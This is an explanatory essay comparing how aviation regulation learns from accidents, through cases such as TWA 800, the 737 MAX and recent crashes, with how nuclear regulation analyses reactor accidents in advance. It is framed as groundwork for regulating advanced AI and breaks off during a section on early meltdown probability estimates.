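# Aviation and nuclear regulation compared, and what carries over to advanced AI

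## Two ways of regulating dangerous technology

In both civil aviation and nuclear power, a government agency has to approve a machine as safe before anyone may use it. The sociologist John Downer observes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that the two industries look alike from outside: the industrial world has built jetliners and reactors for about equally long, both machines are complex and must almost never fail, and most countries oversee them through similar institutions. But aviation has become safe mainly by learning from accidents. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators then correct the cause. Nuclear regulation relies more on engineers trying to predict how a reactor could fail and building defences before it starts up.

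People usually explain the difference by the size of the worst accident. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, but a severe reactor accident could harm far more, so nobody wants to rely on such accidents to learn how to prevent them. People who write rules for advanced AI now borrow from both industries, so it matters whether this explanation is right.

### What a safety regulator does

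A safety regulator is a public body with legal power over a hazardous activity. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) lists the functions of a national nuclear regulator, most of which would also apply to aviation. The regulator writes rules and guidance. It authorises facilities and activities, but the applicant must first submit "an adequate demonstration of safety", so the burden of proof is on the applicant. The regulator reviews the evidence before authorisation and again during the life of the facility, and carries out inspections, sometimes without warning. It also has enforcement duties, which include ordering corrections when a risk emerges that nobody foresaw at approval. It is supposed to devote more effort to larger risks.

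Authorisation comes in two common forms. A licence permits an operator to run a particular facility. Certification is a formal finding that a design, a manufacturer or an operator meets the rules.

Rules can also be prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive rule sets the means, such as the thickness of a wall, while a performance-based rule sets the result and lets the company choose the means. According to *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate prescriptive rules, and fast-moving technology pushed them towards general duties instead. Critics found general duties loose and hard to enforce. Governments responded by making companies document how they comply, which shifts part of the regulator's work from inspecting hardware to reviewing companies' arguments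 about it.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the aviation rules and certifies aircraft designs. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, helps governments agree on international standards. It cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route (Global Issues, *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, 2021).

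The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactors in the United States, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses them in Great Britain. Article III of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Statute authorizes it to set safety standards, according to the IAEA's *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, while national bodies handle licensing and enforcement. Executive Order 14300 calls for a complete revision of the NRC's regulations and gives the agency at most eighteen months to decide on a new reactor, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*.

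### Hazard, frequency, consequence and risk

Four words recur in everything these bodies do, and ordinary speech blurs them.

A hazard is something capable of doing harm. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) defines it in engineering terms, as a source of energy with the potential to cause immediate injury. An aircraft in flight has speed, height and fuel, and a reactor has radioactive material that keeps producing heat after shutdown. This definition fits machines better than it fits a virus or a computer program. For those, it is easier to think of a hazard as any process that does damage once people lose control of it.

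Aviation engineers measure accident frequency per flight-hour, while nuclear engineers measure it per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A meltdown rate that sounds low per reactor-year can be significant across a whole fleet. If a meltdown happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of roughly 400 reactors, the number Downer counts as operating in 2011, would have one every 25 years. The different units also hide a similarity between the industries. Meltdowns do much more damage than crashes, but there are far more jetliners than reactors, so Downer reckons that society needs roughly the same reliability per hour from a reactor as from a jetliner.

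Consequence is the harm done if the accident occurs, in deaths, injuries, contaminated land or money. Risk combines frequency with consequence. The NRC breaks it into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The simplest way to turn the answers into one number is to multiply and add. If accident type *i* has frequency *fᵢ* and consequence *cᵢ*, then

expected loss per year = *f₁c₁* + *f₂c₂* + … + *fₙcₙ*

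An activity that kills one person ten times a year and an activity that kills 10,000 people once in a thousand years both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year. But the first gives its regulator ten accidents a year to study, while the second will probably give none within anyone's career.

In practice, both industries express safety mostly as how often failures occur. Downer notes that aviation's working definition of safety concerns how often aircraft will crash much more than how many people will survive, and that the NRC's risk assessments have essentially been reliability assessments since the 1970s. Aviation rules call a failure "catastrophic" when it would destroy a single aircraft, but in arguments about the worst a technology can do, the word describes an accident that could by itself kill thousands of people or more.

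### Rasmussen's three strategies

Rasmussen, who worked for decades on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, proposed that societies had developed three ways of managing accidents, depending on their size.

| Strategy | Typical accidents | Where the knowledge comes from | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Frequent and small: injuries at work | Statistics over many accidents | Causes |
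| Evolutionary | Infrequent and medium-sized: air crashes, train collisions, ferry accidents, hotel fires | Study of the latest major accident | Causes |
| Analytical | Very rare and unacceptable: reactor meltdowns, runaway reactions in chemical plants | Predictive models | The course of the accident after it has begun |

The hazards on a building site are too numerous and varied to model, but injuries are common enough that a safety manager can change a practice and watch the injury rate. Air crashes are too rare for that to work well, but each one follows a reasonably well-defined course that investigators can reconstruct and designers can add a defence against. These defences accumulate over decades. This is the evolutionary strategy, or more plainly, learning from accidents.

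Rasmussen argued that reactor accidents must be so rare that past ones cannot guide design. Engineers instead have to predict them, using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of the individual failures that together would lead to an accident. The plant has several independent defences, so a full accident requires all of them to fail at once. If each of three defences fails once in every hundred times the plant needs it, and the failures really are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Nobody can observe such rare events directly, but operators can test each defence often enough to check the one-in-a-hundred figure. The assumptions behind the prediction also become the standard against which managers monitor the plant, a role that past accidents play in aviation.

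Rasmussen separated these strategies by the size of the accident, but also by whether the system itself constrains how an accident unfolds. Summaries of his work tend to give the impression that only size matters. In a chemical plant with several barriers, the structure of the plant limits the paths a release can take, so designers can aim to stop an accident after it starts. When a ferry begins to capsize, what happens next depends on the circumstances of the day, so protection has to come from removing the causes beforehand. A technology with an enormous worst case could therefore still be a poor candidate for the analytical strategy if nobody can say what paths an accident would take.

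Step-by-step correction also depends on the pace of change. In the chemical industry, for example, a new product or process can go from conception to large-scale production in a very short time (Rasmussen and Svedung, *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, 2000). If next year's plant doesn't resemble last year's, the lessons of past accidents go out of date before anyone can use them.

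Underneath the classification lies a claim about what people will put up with. In a mature society, Rasmussen wrote, there appears to be an inverse relation between the size of an accident and the frequency that society accepts. He drew it as a line falling at 45 degrees on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the two axes have the same scale, frequency multiplied by loss stays constant along such a line:

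*f* × *N* = *k*

Here *N* is the loss in one accident, *f* is the accepted frequency of accidents of that size, and *k* is a constant. An accident with ten times the loss is accepted a tenth as often. If a society tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once a year, the line allows one that kills 10,000 once a century and one that kills a million once in 10,000 years. Designers cannot refine a machine by correcting its latest accident if they must wait a century for it, so the line implies that they need to predict such accidents.

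Rasmussen relied on the line more than the evidence for it justifies. Rasmussen and Svedung support it with a chart, adapted from earlier work by W. G. Johnson, that plots accidents per million working hours against the average time charged to each accident, for the chemical industries, for construction and for all industries together. These workplace accidents give some idea of how often injuries of different severity happened, but it takes a long extrapolation to estimate from them how often a public would accept a meltdown. It is hard to dispute that larger accidents must be rarer, but the 45-degree slope is better read as an illustration.

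### The argument from the worst accident

Rasmussen's reasoning about reactors contains most of a more general argument, which would apply to any technology with a bad enough worst case. Written out, it has four premises:

1. One accident could kill very many people.
2. Accidents will be too few and too costly to learn from.
3. Analysis can find the important failures in advance.
4. The precautions cost less than the harm they prevent.

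The conclusion is that operators must show safety before operation begins, and that the defences must still work after the first failure.

One premise can be true when another is false, and much of the disagreement about reactors and other technologies is about just one of them. Whether a single accident could kill very many people depends on the technology. Rasmussen placed nuclear power in his top class because the potential damage is "very large". He gave no number of deaths, and the death tolls of actual reactor accidents are a separate matter.

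The premise about learning combines two claims, that accidents are too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn and that there are too few of them to learn from. Either can be true without the other. Rasmussen derived the scarcity from the safety target. Society accepts such accidents only at very long intervals, so there will be few of them as long as the target is met. Downer attributes the scarcity to the reactors themselves. There are only a few hundred, of several types, and even plants of the same type differ because their builders adapt them to local earthquakes and floods, so a lesson from one often does not apply to another. On Downer's account, a technology with small accidents could also be hard to learn from if few copies exist and they differ, while a very dangerous technology produced in thousands of identical copies might yield plenty of evidence. Some of that evidence would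 come from precursors, which are events that could have become accidents if one or more other things had gone wrong.

Downer mainly disputes the premise that analysis can find the important failures. He argues that tests and models always leave something out, and that even a small omission matters at the reliability reactors require. *Rational Accidents*, his later book, extends the point to deep-sea drilling platforms and other technologies that society cannot allow to fail, arguing that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors. Rasmussen was more hopeful, provided that the hazard is well defined, the system is stable enough to bound the accident, and the analysts state their assumptions openly.

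If Downer is right, a demonstration of safety before operation is less valuable, since it may rest on an error that nobody can see, and defences that still work after an unforeseen failure are more valuable. The argument also leaves out a third option, which is to make the worst accident smaller or do without the technology. Downer partly considers this option. He suggests planning seriously for meltdowns, questions clustering reactors on one site, and raises the possibility of reconsidering nuclear energy altogether.

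The premise about cost is the only one that Rasmussen's classification doesn't support, because the classification doesn't compare costs. In the simplest case, a precaution that lowers the frequency of an accident from *f₀* to *f₁* is worth paying for if its yearly cost is less than (*f₀* − *f₁*) × *c*, where *c* is the harm done by one accident, in money. For very rare accidents, both frequencies come from the predictive analysis, so an error in the analysis carries over into the judgement about cost. Anyone who doubts that analysts can find the important failures should therefore also doubt precise claims that a given precaution is or isn't worth its cost.

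Defences that survive a first failure can also make that failure hard to notice, a problem Rasmussen recognised. Engineers call several barriers in series "defence in depth". When one barrier fails, or when staff bypass it to save time, nothing visible happens because the others still hold. Under pressure to cut costs, the barriers tend to decay one after another until an ordinary slip causes an accident. Rasmussen attributed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to this kind of slow drift in how organisations behaved, rather than to a coincidence of independent failures. Regulators therefore need to keep inspecting a plant after approving it, because it will soon differ from the plant they approved.

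### Where the methods overlap

Neither industry uses one method alone. The FAA must approve every new airliner design before it carries passengers, and its formal procedure, which combines test results with models of the whole system, closely resembles the nuclear one. Airliners also have defences that work after a first failure, such as more engines than they need to stay in the air. The NRC lists evaluating operational experience as one of the five main components of its work, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led it to put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). Rasmussen expected a mix of methods even within a single plant. Unnecessary shutdowns are expensive, so operators work hard to remove the causes of false alarms, while the shutdown system protects against accidents whose causes nobody has removed.

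Aviation and nuclear regulation differ in emphasis, most clearly after approval. Airlines fly thousands of near-identical aircraft almost continuously, so over the years the service record shows whether the FAA's estimate of a design's reliability was about right. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide the same check, so the NRC may never learn whether its own estimates were accurate.

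## How aviation regulation learns from accidents

A service record improves safety only if somebody collects it, works out what went wrong and can make every operator of the same aircraft type fix the fault. In aviation, different institutions do these jobs. Most of this work happens after an aircraft enters service, but it also changes the rules that new designs must meet.

### From design to correction

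In the United States, a manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then shows by calculation, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets each one. The FAA delegates many of the detailed findings to the manufacturer's employees. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires it to show that its factory can build copies that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs an operating certificate that covers its maintenance, training and procedures.

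Once an aircraft is in service, airlines must report certain failures to the FAA, such as engine fires and serious cracks. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. This is an order to inspect the aircraft, modify it or restrict how crews fly it, usually by a deadline. Nobody may legally operate an aircraft that does not comply.

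A directive deals with one model. When the fault lies in the design rules themselves, the FAA has to change them, which takes much longer because it must publish a proposal, invite comments and estimate the costs. A new design rule normally applies only to future designs, unless the FAA also orders airlines to refit the aircraft they already have.

### Where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from

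The best-known number in aviation safety belongs to section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the general rule for an airliner's systems. It requires engineers to list the ways in which systems could fail, judge how bad each outcome would be, and show that worse outcomes are rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, gives these limits:

| Severity | Effect | Highest allowed frequency, roughly |
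|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 flight-hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight-hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight-hours |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight-hours |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the frequency of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its system failures together could cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours. But nobody could check that total without first analysing every system on the aircraft. The British authority therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than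 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour for all systems together

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a former association of European regulators, repeated this derivation in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis*, and admitted that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers.

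The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, and an aircraft has many kinds. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 75,000 hours, one kind of catastrophic failure at the limit would probably never happen (the expected number is 0.075), but 100 kinds at the limit would together be expected to cause seven or eight crashes. The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals. Whether anyone can verify a probability that small is a separate problem.

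Two other requirements probably matter more. The first is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight and design the aircraft to survive it. The second is a limit on hidden failures. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a backup part fails four times in a million hours, and a failure can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so the chance that the backup has already failed when it is needed can reach 1 in 250. The main part fails once in ten million hours. The chance of both failing is within the limit of one in a billion per hour, but the design still doesn't comply, because the chance of a hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000.

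Under the guidance, a calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen. These probabilities were never meant to cover software errors. The JAA considered it infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in a program after testing, so regulators look at how carefully the company developed it.

### Finding precursors

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

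The FAA responded with a national reporting programme, and in 1976 it had NASA take over running it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before it passes on the lesson. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

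Many airlines also download recorded data from ordinary flights and search it for problems such as approaches flown too fast or too steeply. The data reveals events that the crew never noticed or would rather not mention, while voluntary reports can explain why the crew did what they did. Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how often something happens, though, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

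But a precursor helps only if someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found more than 15,000 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

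The NTSB's final report blamed an overloaded controller, the design of the helicopter routes and failures in sharing safety data, according to FOX 5 DC's *Flight 5342 families urge Congress to pass aviation safety reforms* (2026). A review by the National Academies, published on 18 November 2026, concluded that the FAA and the Army had done too little to identify and address the recurring risk of collision, and that some of the weaknesses remain (UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) summarises its 25 recommendations). This is a worse failure for the learning method than an accident nobody could have foreseen, because there were plenty of warnings before the crash and too little was done about them.

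### Investigators who cannot punish or command

The international rules for accident investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can pursue those questions separately. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

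Accident investigators are kept separate from the regulator partly because people talk more freely to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. A search for blame also tends to stop at the last person who made a mistake. If a controller directs two aircraft into each other, it is easy to blame the controller and much harder to ask who designed the route and set the staffing levels. Often it was the regulator, so the investigator should not work for it. At Reagan National, for example, the FAA wrote the rules, managed the airspace and employed the controllers.

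The drawback of the NTSB's independence is that it can only recommend changes. It made 50 recommendations after the collision, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The FAA has responded to 33 of them, and the NTSB has called 11 of those responses unacceptable, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. One dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position through its counterpart, ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry the receiver. The Army helicopter wasn't broadcasting on the night of the collision.

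The FAA did make other changes. It restricted helicopters near the airport and cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, later allowing 30. By May 2026 it had stopped letting controllers near congested airports rely on helicopter and airliner pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB and the victims' families went to Congress about the receivers. House and Senate leaders announced on 17 November 2026 that they had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already carry ADS-B Out, but the rules for military aircraft remained unsettled (AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026)). If Congress doesn't pass a bill by the end of the year, it will have to start again.

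The Air India crash tests Annex 13 in a different way. On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported a month later that both fuel-control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after take-off, which cut off fuel to the engines. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied it (NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026)). The bureau did not establish why the switches moved.

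The captain's father and a safety charity have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. The government replies that Annex 13 gives the bureau sole authority to investigate, and that the purpose is to prevent accidents rather than establish liability (Hindustan Times, *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court*). The bureau also says the law forbids it to disclose the cockpit recordings to outsiders (Saxena 2026, *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe*). This confidentiality protects frank testimony, but it means the public has to trust the investigator. The petitioners don't, partly because they allege that three of the five investigators came from the aviation regulator (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*).

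On 18 November 2026 the government told the court that the investigation was nearly finished, and the court allowed two more weeks. A pilots' federation has since asked the bureau to examine a serious electrical failure on the same aircraft in 2022, though it does not claim that this caused the crash. No date has been set for the final report (Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026)). Under Annex 13 the report should appear within twelve months if possible, and seventeen had passed by the November hearing. Nobody can choose the right correction until investigators know why the switches moved, because a directive could fix a faulty switch but would not address a deliberate act by a pilot.

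### TWA 800 and the fuel-tank rule

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island twelve minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB recovered and reassembled much of the wreckage, and concluded in August 2000 that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded. It never established for certain what had ignited the vapour, but the most likely source was a short circuit that let too much voltage into the wiring of the fuel gauge.

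The more important finding was that the design rules relied on keeping every spark out of a fuel tank and accepted that the vapour inside would sometimes be flammable. On the 747, air-conditioning units beneath the centre tank warmed it and made the vapour easier to ignite. The NTSB argued that nobody could count on eliminating every ignition source, so designers should also make the vapour less flammable, a correction that did not depend on identifying the spark.

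The NTSB made its first recommendations on flammable vapour in fuel tanks in December 1996, five months after the crash of TWA Flight 800. In 2001 the FAA ordered manufacturers to re-examine their tanks for ignition sources, but an industry advisory group judged that filling tanks with inert gas was too expensive. In March of that year, the centre tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok and killed a member of the cabin crew. FAA engineers then built a simpler system that filters much of the oxygen out of air drawn from the engines and feeds the remaining nitrogen-rich air into the tank. In July 2008, twelve years after the TWA crash, the FAA issued a rule that limits how much of the time a tank may be flammable and leaves the method to the manufacturer. Airlines had until the end of 2017 to finish refitting their older jets.

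The effort to prevent fuel-tank explosions after the 747 accident succeeded, but it took 21 years. Few other industries keep working on one accident for that long, and the result protects people on other aircraft with heated fuel tanks, even those that otherwise have little in common with the 747. The delay was tolerable mainly because such explosions were very rare.

Many corrections of this kind have made flying much safer. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is about one per 12 million flight-hours. The British authority assumed one severe accident per million hours for the 1960s, which suggests a roughly tenfold improvement, though the definitions differ. Single years vary a lot because the numbers are so small. IATA counted one fatal accident with 72 deaths in 2023 and seven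 with 244 deaths on board in 2024, while the Washington and Ahmedabad accidents alone killed 327 people in 2025.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in those conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do so again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

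Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS and rated it "major" in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond with an existing procedure. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic outcomes, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had rated the failure catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

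The NTSB later found that when Boeing tested its assumption about pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the failed sensor. The test pilots therefore never faced the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. Boeing's analysis followed the accepted method, but its assumption about pilots was wrong.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault in flight. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. Their written report left out that step and one of the main warnings, so the maintenance staff didn't know how serious the event had been. The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with another crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

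The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It reminded pilots of the existing procedure and described the symptoms of a bad sensor, but did not name MCAS. Boeing began work on a software fix. In early December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the defect would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The MAX kept flying, and the estimate became public a year later at a hearing of the House transportation committee.

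On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew had switched off the stabiliser motor as the directive prescribed, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The MAX did not carry passengers again in the United States until late 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event.

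### Flying with a known defect

The 15 expected crashes were spread over several decades and 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew for 25 years, that is one crash per 8,000 aircraft-years. Only about 350 were in service that winter, so half a year of flying came to 175 aircraft-years, with roughly a 2 per cent chance of another crash. On those numbers, the FAA could reasonably think it had time to update the software while the aircraft kept flying.

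Regulators constantly judge whether aircraft with a known defect can keep flying. Every directive with a deadline allows this until the deadline, and airlines could hardly operate if each discovery grounded a fleet. The FAA also had reasons in December 2018 to see the Lion Air crash as partly a local problem, since the airline had fitted a miscalibrated sensor and returned the aircraft to service after repeated faults.

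The 2 per cent estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Boeing's original rating had relied on a similar belief, and the Lion Air crash was evidence against it. Two crews were known to have met the fault, and one of them had died. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2 per cent. Two flights are too few to establish the failure rate, and other crews could in principle have handled the fault without anyone noticing. But if half of all crews would fail, the expected number of crashes over the same six months rises fifty-fold, from 0.02 to about one.

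So the FAA's mistake was to trust the assumption more than the evidence from the accident. It could have recognized that the assumption didn't have to be very wrong for a grounding to make sense. A grounding is expensive, but a regulator can lift it within weeks if the fear turns out to be unfounded.

Congress addressed the same weakness with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. At Congress's direction, the FAA revised its guidance on section 25.1309 to stress that manufacturers must clearly document certain failures and how long pilots would take to respond to them.

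## How nuclear regulation analyses accidents in advance

It took two crashes to establish that Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor. Nuclear regulators want companies to find such mistakes before a reactor starts up. At first, engineers chose a limited set of accidents and designed the plant to survive each one. Since the 1970s they have also tried to list every way the fuel could melt and estimate how often each would happen. Both methods have to account for the fact that switching off a reactor does not make it safe.

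### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay, after the control rods have stopped the splitting. This decay heat is about 6.5 per cent of the reactor's heat output before shutdown, falling to 1.5 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. A large reactor typically turns about 3,000 megawatts of heat into 1,000 megawatts of electricity. A day after shutdown, it still produces about 12 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 17 tonnes of cold water an hour.

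If nobody replaces that water, the level falls until the fuel is uncovered and begins to heat up. It melts at roughly 2,800°C. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), only melting fuel in the core could release large amounts of radioactivity. Reactors therefore have more than one system for removing decay heat, and an emergency core cooling system that pumps in water if a pipe breaks.

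A reactor still needs water and usually electricity for days after shutdown, whatever caused the shutdown, whereas an airliner in trouble can land, and the danger is mostly over once the passengers are out.

### The barriers between the fuel and the public

The fuel is a ceramic that retains most of its radioactive material as long as it stays solid. Sealed metal tubes called cladding surround it. Outside the cladding, a steel vessel and pipework hold the cooling water, and a containment building encloses everything. These are the main physical barriers in the NRC's defence in depth.

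A containment building is useful even if it eventually fails. The Reactor Safety Study predicted that a molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor. Until then, much of the radioactive material would settle on surfaces inside the building, and water sprays and filters would remove more of it from the air. The delay would also give people nearby time to leave.

Distance is the oldest protection. In the early years of the American programme, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor, which Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history of nuclear risk assessment, reproduces:

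distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts of heat)

A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, needed five miles between it and the public. A modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17, which would rule out many sites near the cities that use the electricity. Containment buildings allowed companies to build closer, but American policy still favours less populated sites and requires emergency plans. In Britain, according to the HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, planning authorities must carefully consider new developments near a nuclear site so that the population does not steadily rise to an undesirable level.

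Several of these defences work after the first failure, and even after the fuel has melted. Bartel reports that the public received no significant radiation dose when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Aircraft have backups too, but most of them help the crew keep control. Once a wing has broken or the aircraft has stalled close to the ground, little remains to protect the people on board except strong seats, usable exits and a quick fire crew.

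The barriers are less independent than they look on a diagram. In 1966, while reviewing two large new reactors, American experts realised that a molten core might break through the steel vessel and then the containment building. A cooling failure could therefore destroy the barrier meant to contain its effects. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, describes the argument that followed. The reactor builder General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that nobody would need to design the containment for a meltdown. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, answered that the company had missed the value of independent defences that differ in nature and purpose.

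The AEC kept the containment requirement but weakened it. Its 1965 draft design rules required the building to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the industry could no longer claim that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. It now had to claim that such an accident was very unlikely, and nobody had a trustworthy estimate of its probability.

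### Design-basis accidents and single failures

The AEC had so far managed without such numbers by using design-basis accidents, which engineers must assume will happen and which the plant must withstand without exceeding set limits on damage and radiation. Bartel's examples include a major break in the cooling system, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main coolant pump. Losing outside electricity is included because it is a credible way for an accident to start. A meteor strike is possible, but the AEC did not consider it credible, so designers could ignore it.

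The Code of Federal Regulations' *Seismic and Geologic Siting Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* also requires a plant's essential equipment to keep working through earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and tsunamis. The regulator and the company still have to agree on how large an earthquake or how high a wave to plan for.

Engineers calculate what every important part has to do in each assumed accident. If a certain pipe breaks, for example, the emergency pumps may need to deliver a certain flow within a certain number of seconds. These required functions and values are the plant's design bases. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999), from the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, explains the term for reactor owners. The design bases also give inspectors something definite to check, such as whether a pump delivers the required flow.

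The single-failure criterion requires designers to assume that one safety component fails in addition to the accident, and the system must still work without it. Failures that follow from one event count together as a single failure. The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which date from 1971, set the minimum requirements for American water-cooled reactors. Criterion 17, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*, applies the idea to electricity. If the outside supply is lost, the plant's own supply must be sufficient on its own, "assuming a single failure". If one emergency generator can carry the load, the plant therefore needs at least two.

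The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures is similar, but it covers the failure of one part during a flight. The nuclear rule requires analysts to assume that an accident has already begun and that one of the defences against it is unavailable.

The criterion has gaps. It does not require protection against two unrelated failures at the same moment, however likely they are. In an August 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, the introduction to the General Design Criteria also still lists unfinished points, including whether to design against single failures of "passive" parts in fluid systems, such as a burst pipe.

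A mistake shared by all the backups is even harder to handle. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several defences that everyone had assumed would fail independently. Two pumps are no better than one if the same mechanic has maintained both incorrectly. The problem is acute in digital equipment because identical programs contain identical errors. The *CCF Criteria Summary*, a table of criteria for such failures, puts a single malfunction within the design basis but a digital design defect beyond it. Analysts must use pessimistic assumptions for the malfunction but may use realistic ones for the shared defect.

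### Farmer's curve and the first estimates

Early attempts to calculate the probability of a meltdown went badly. In 1957, WASH-740, a study for the AEC, estimated that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts on the probability, and they suggested about one in a million per reactor-year. According to Bartel, some refused to give a number because it would encourage the belief that anyone could know the probability.

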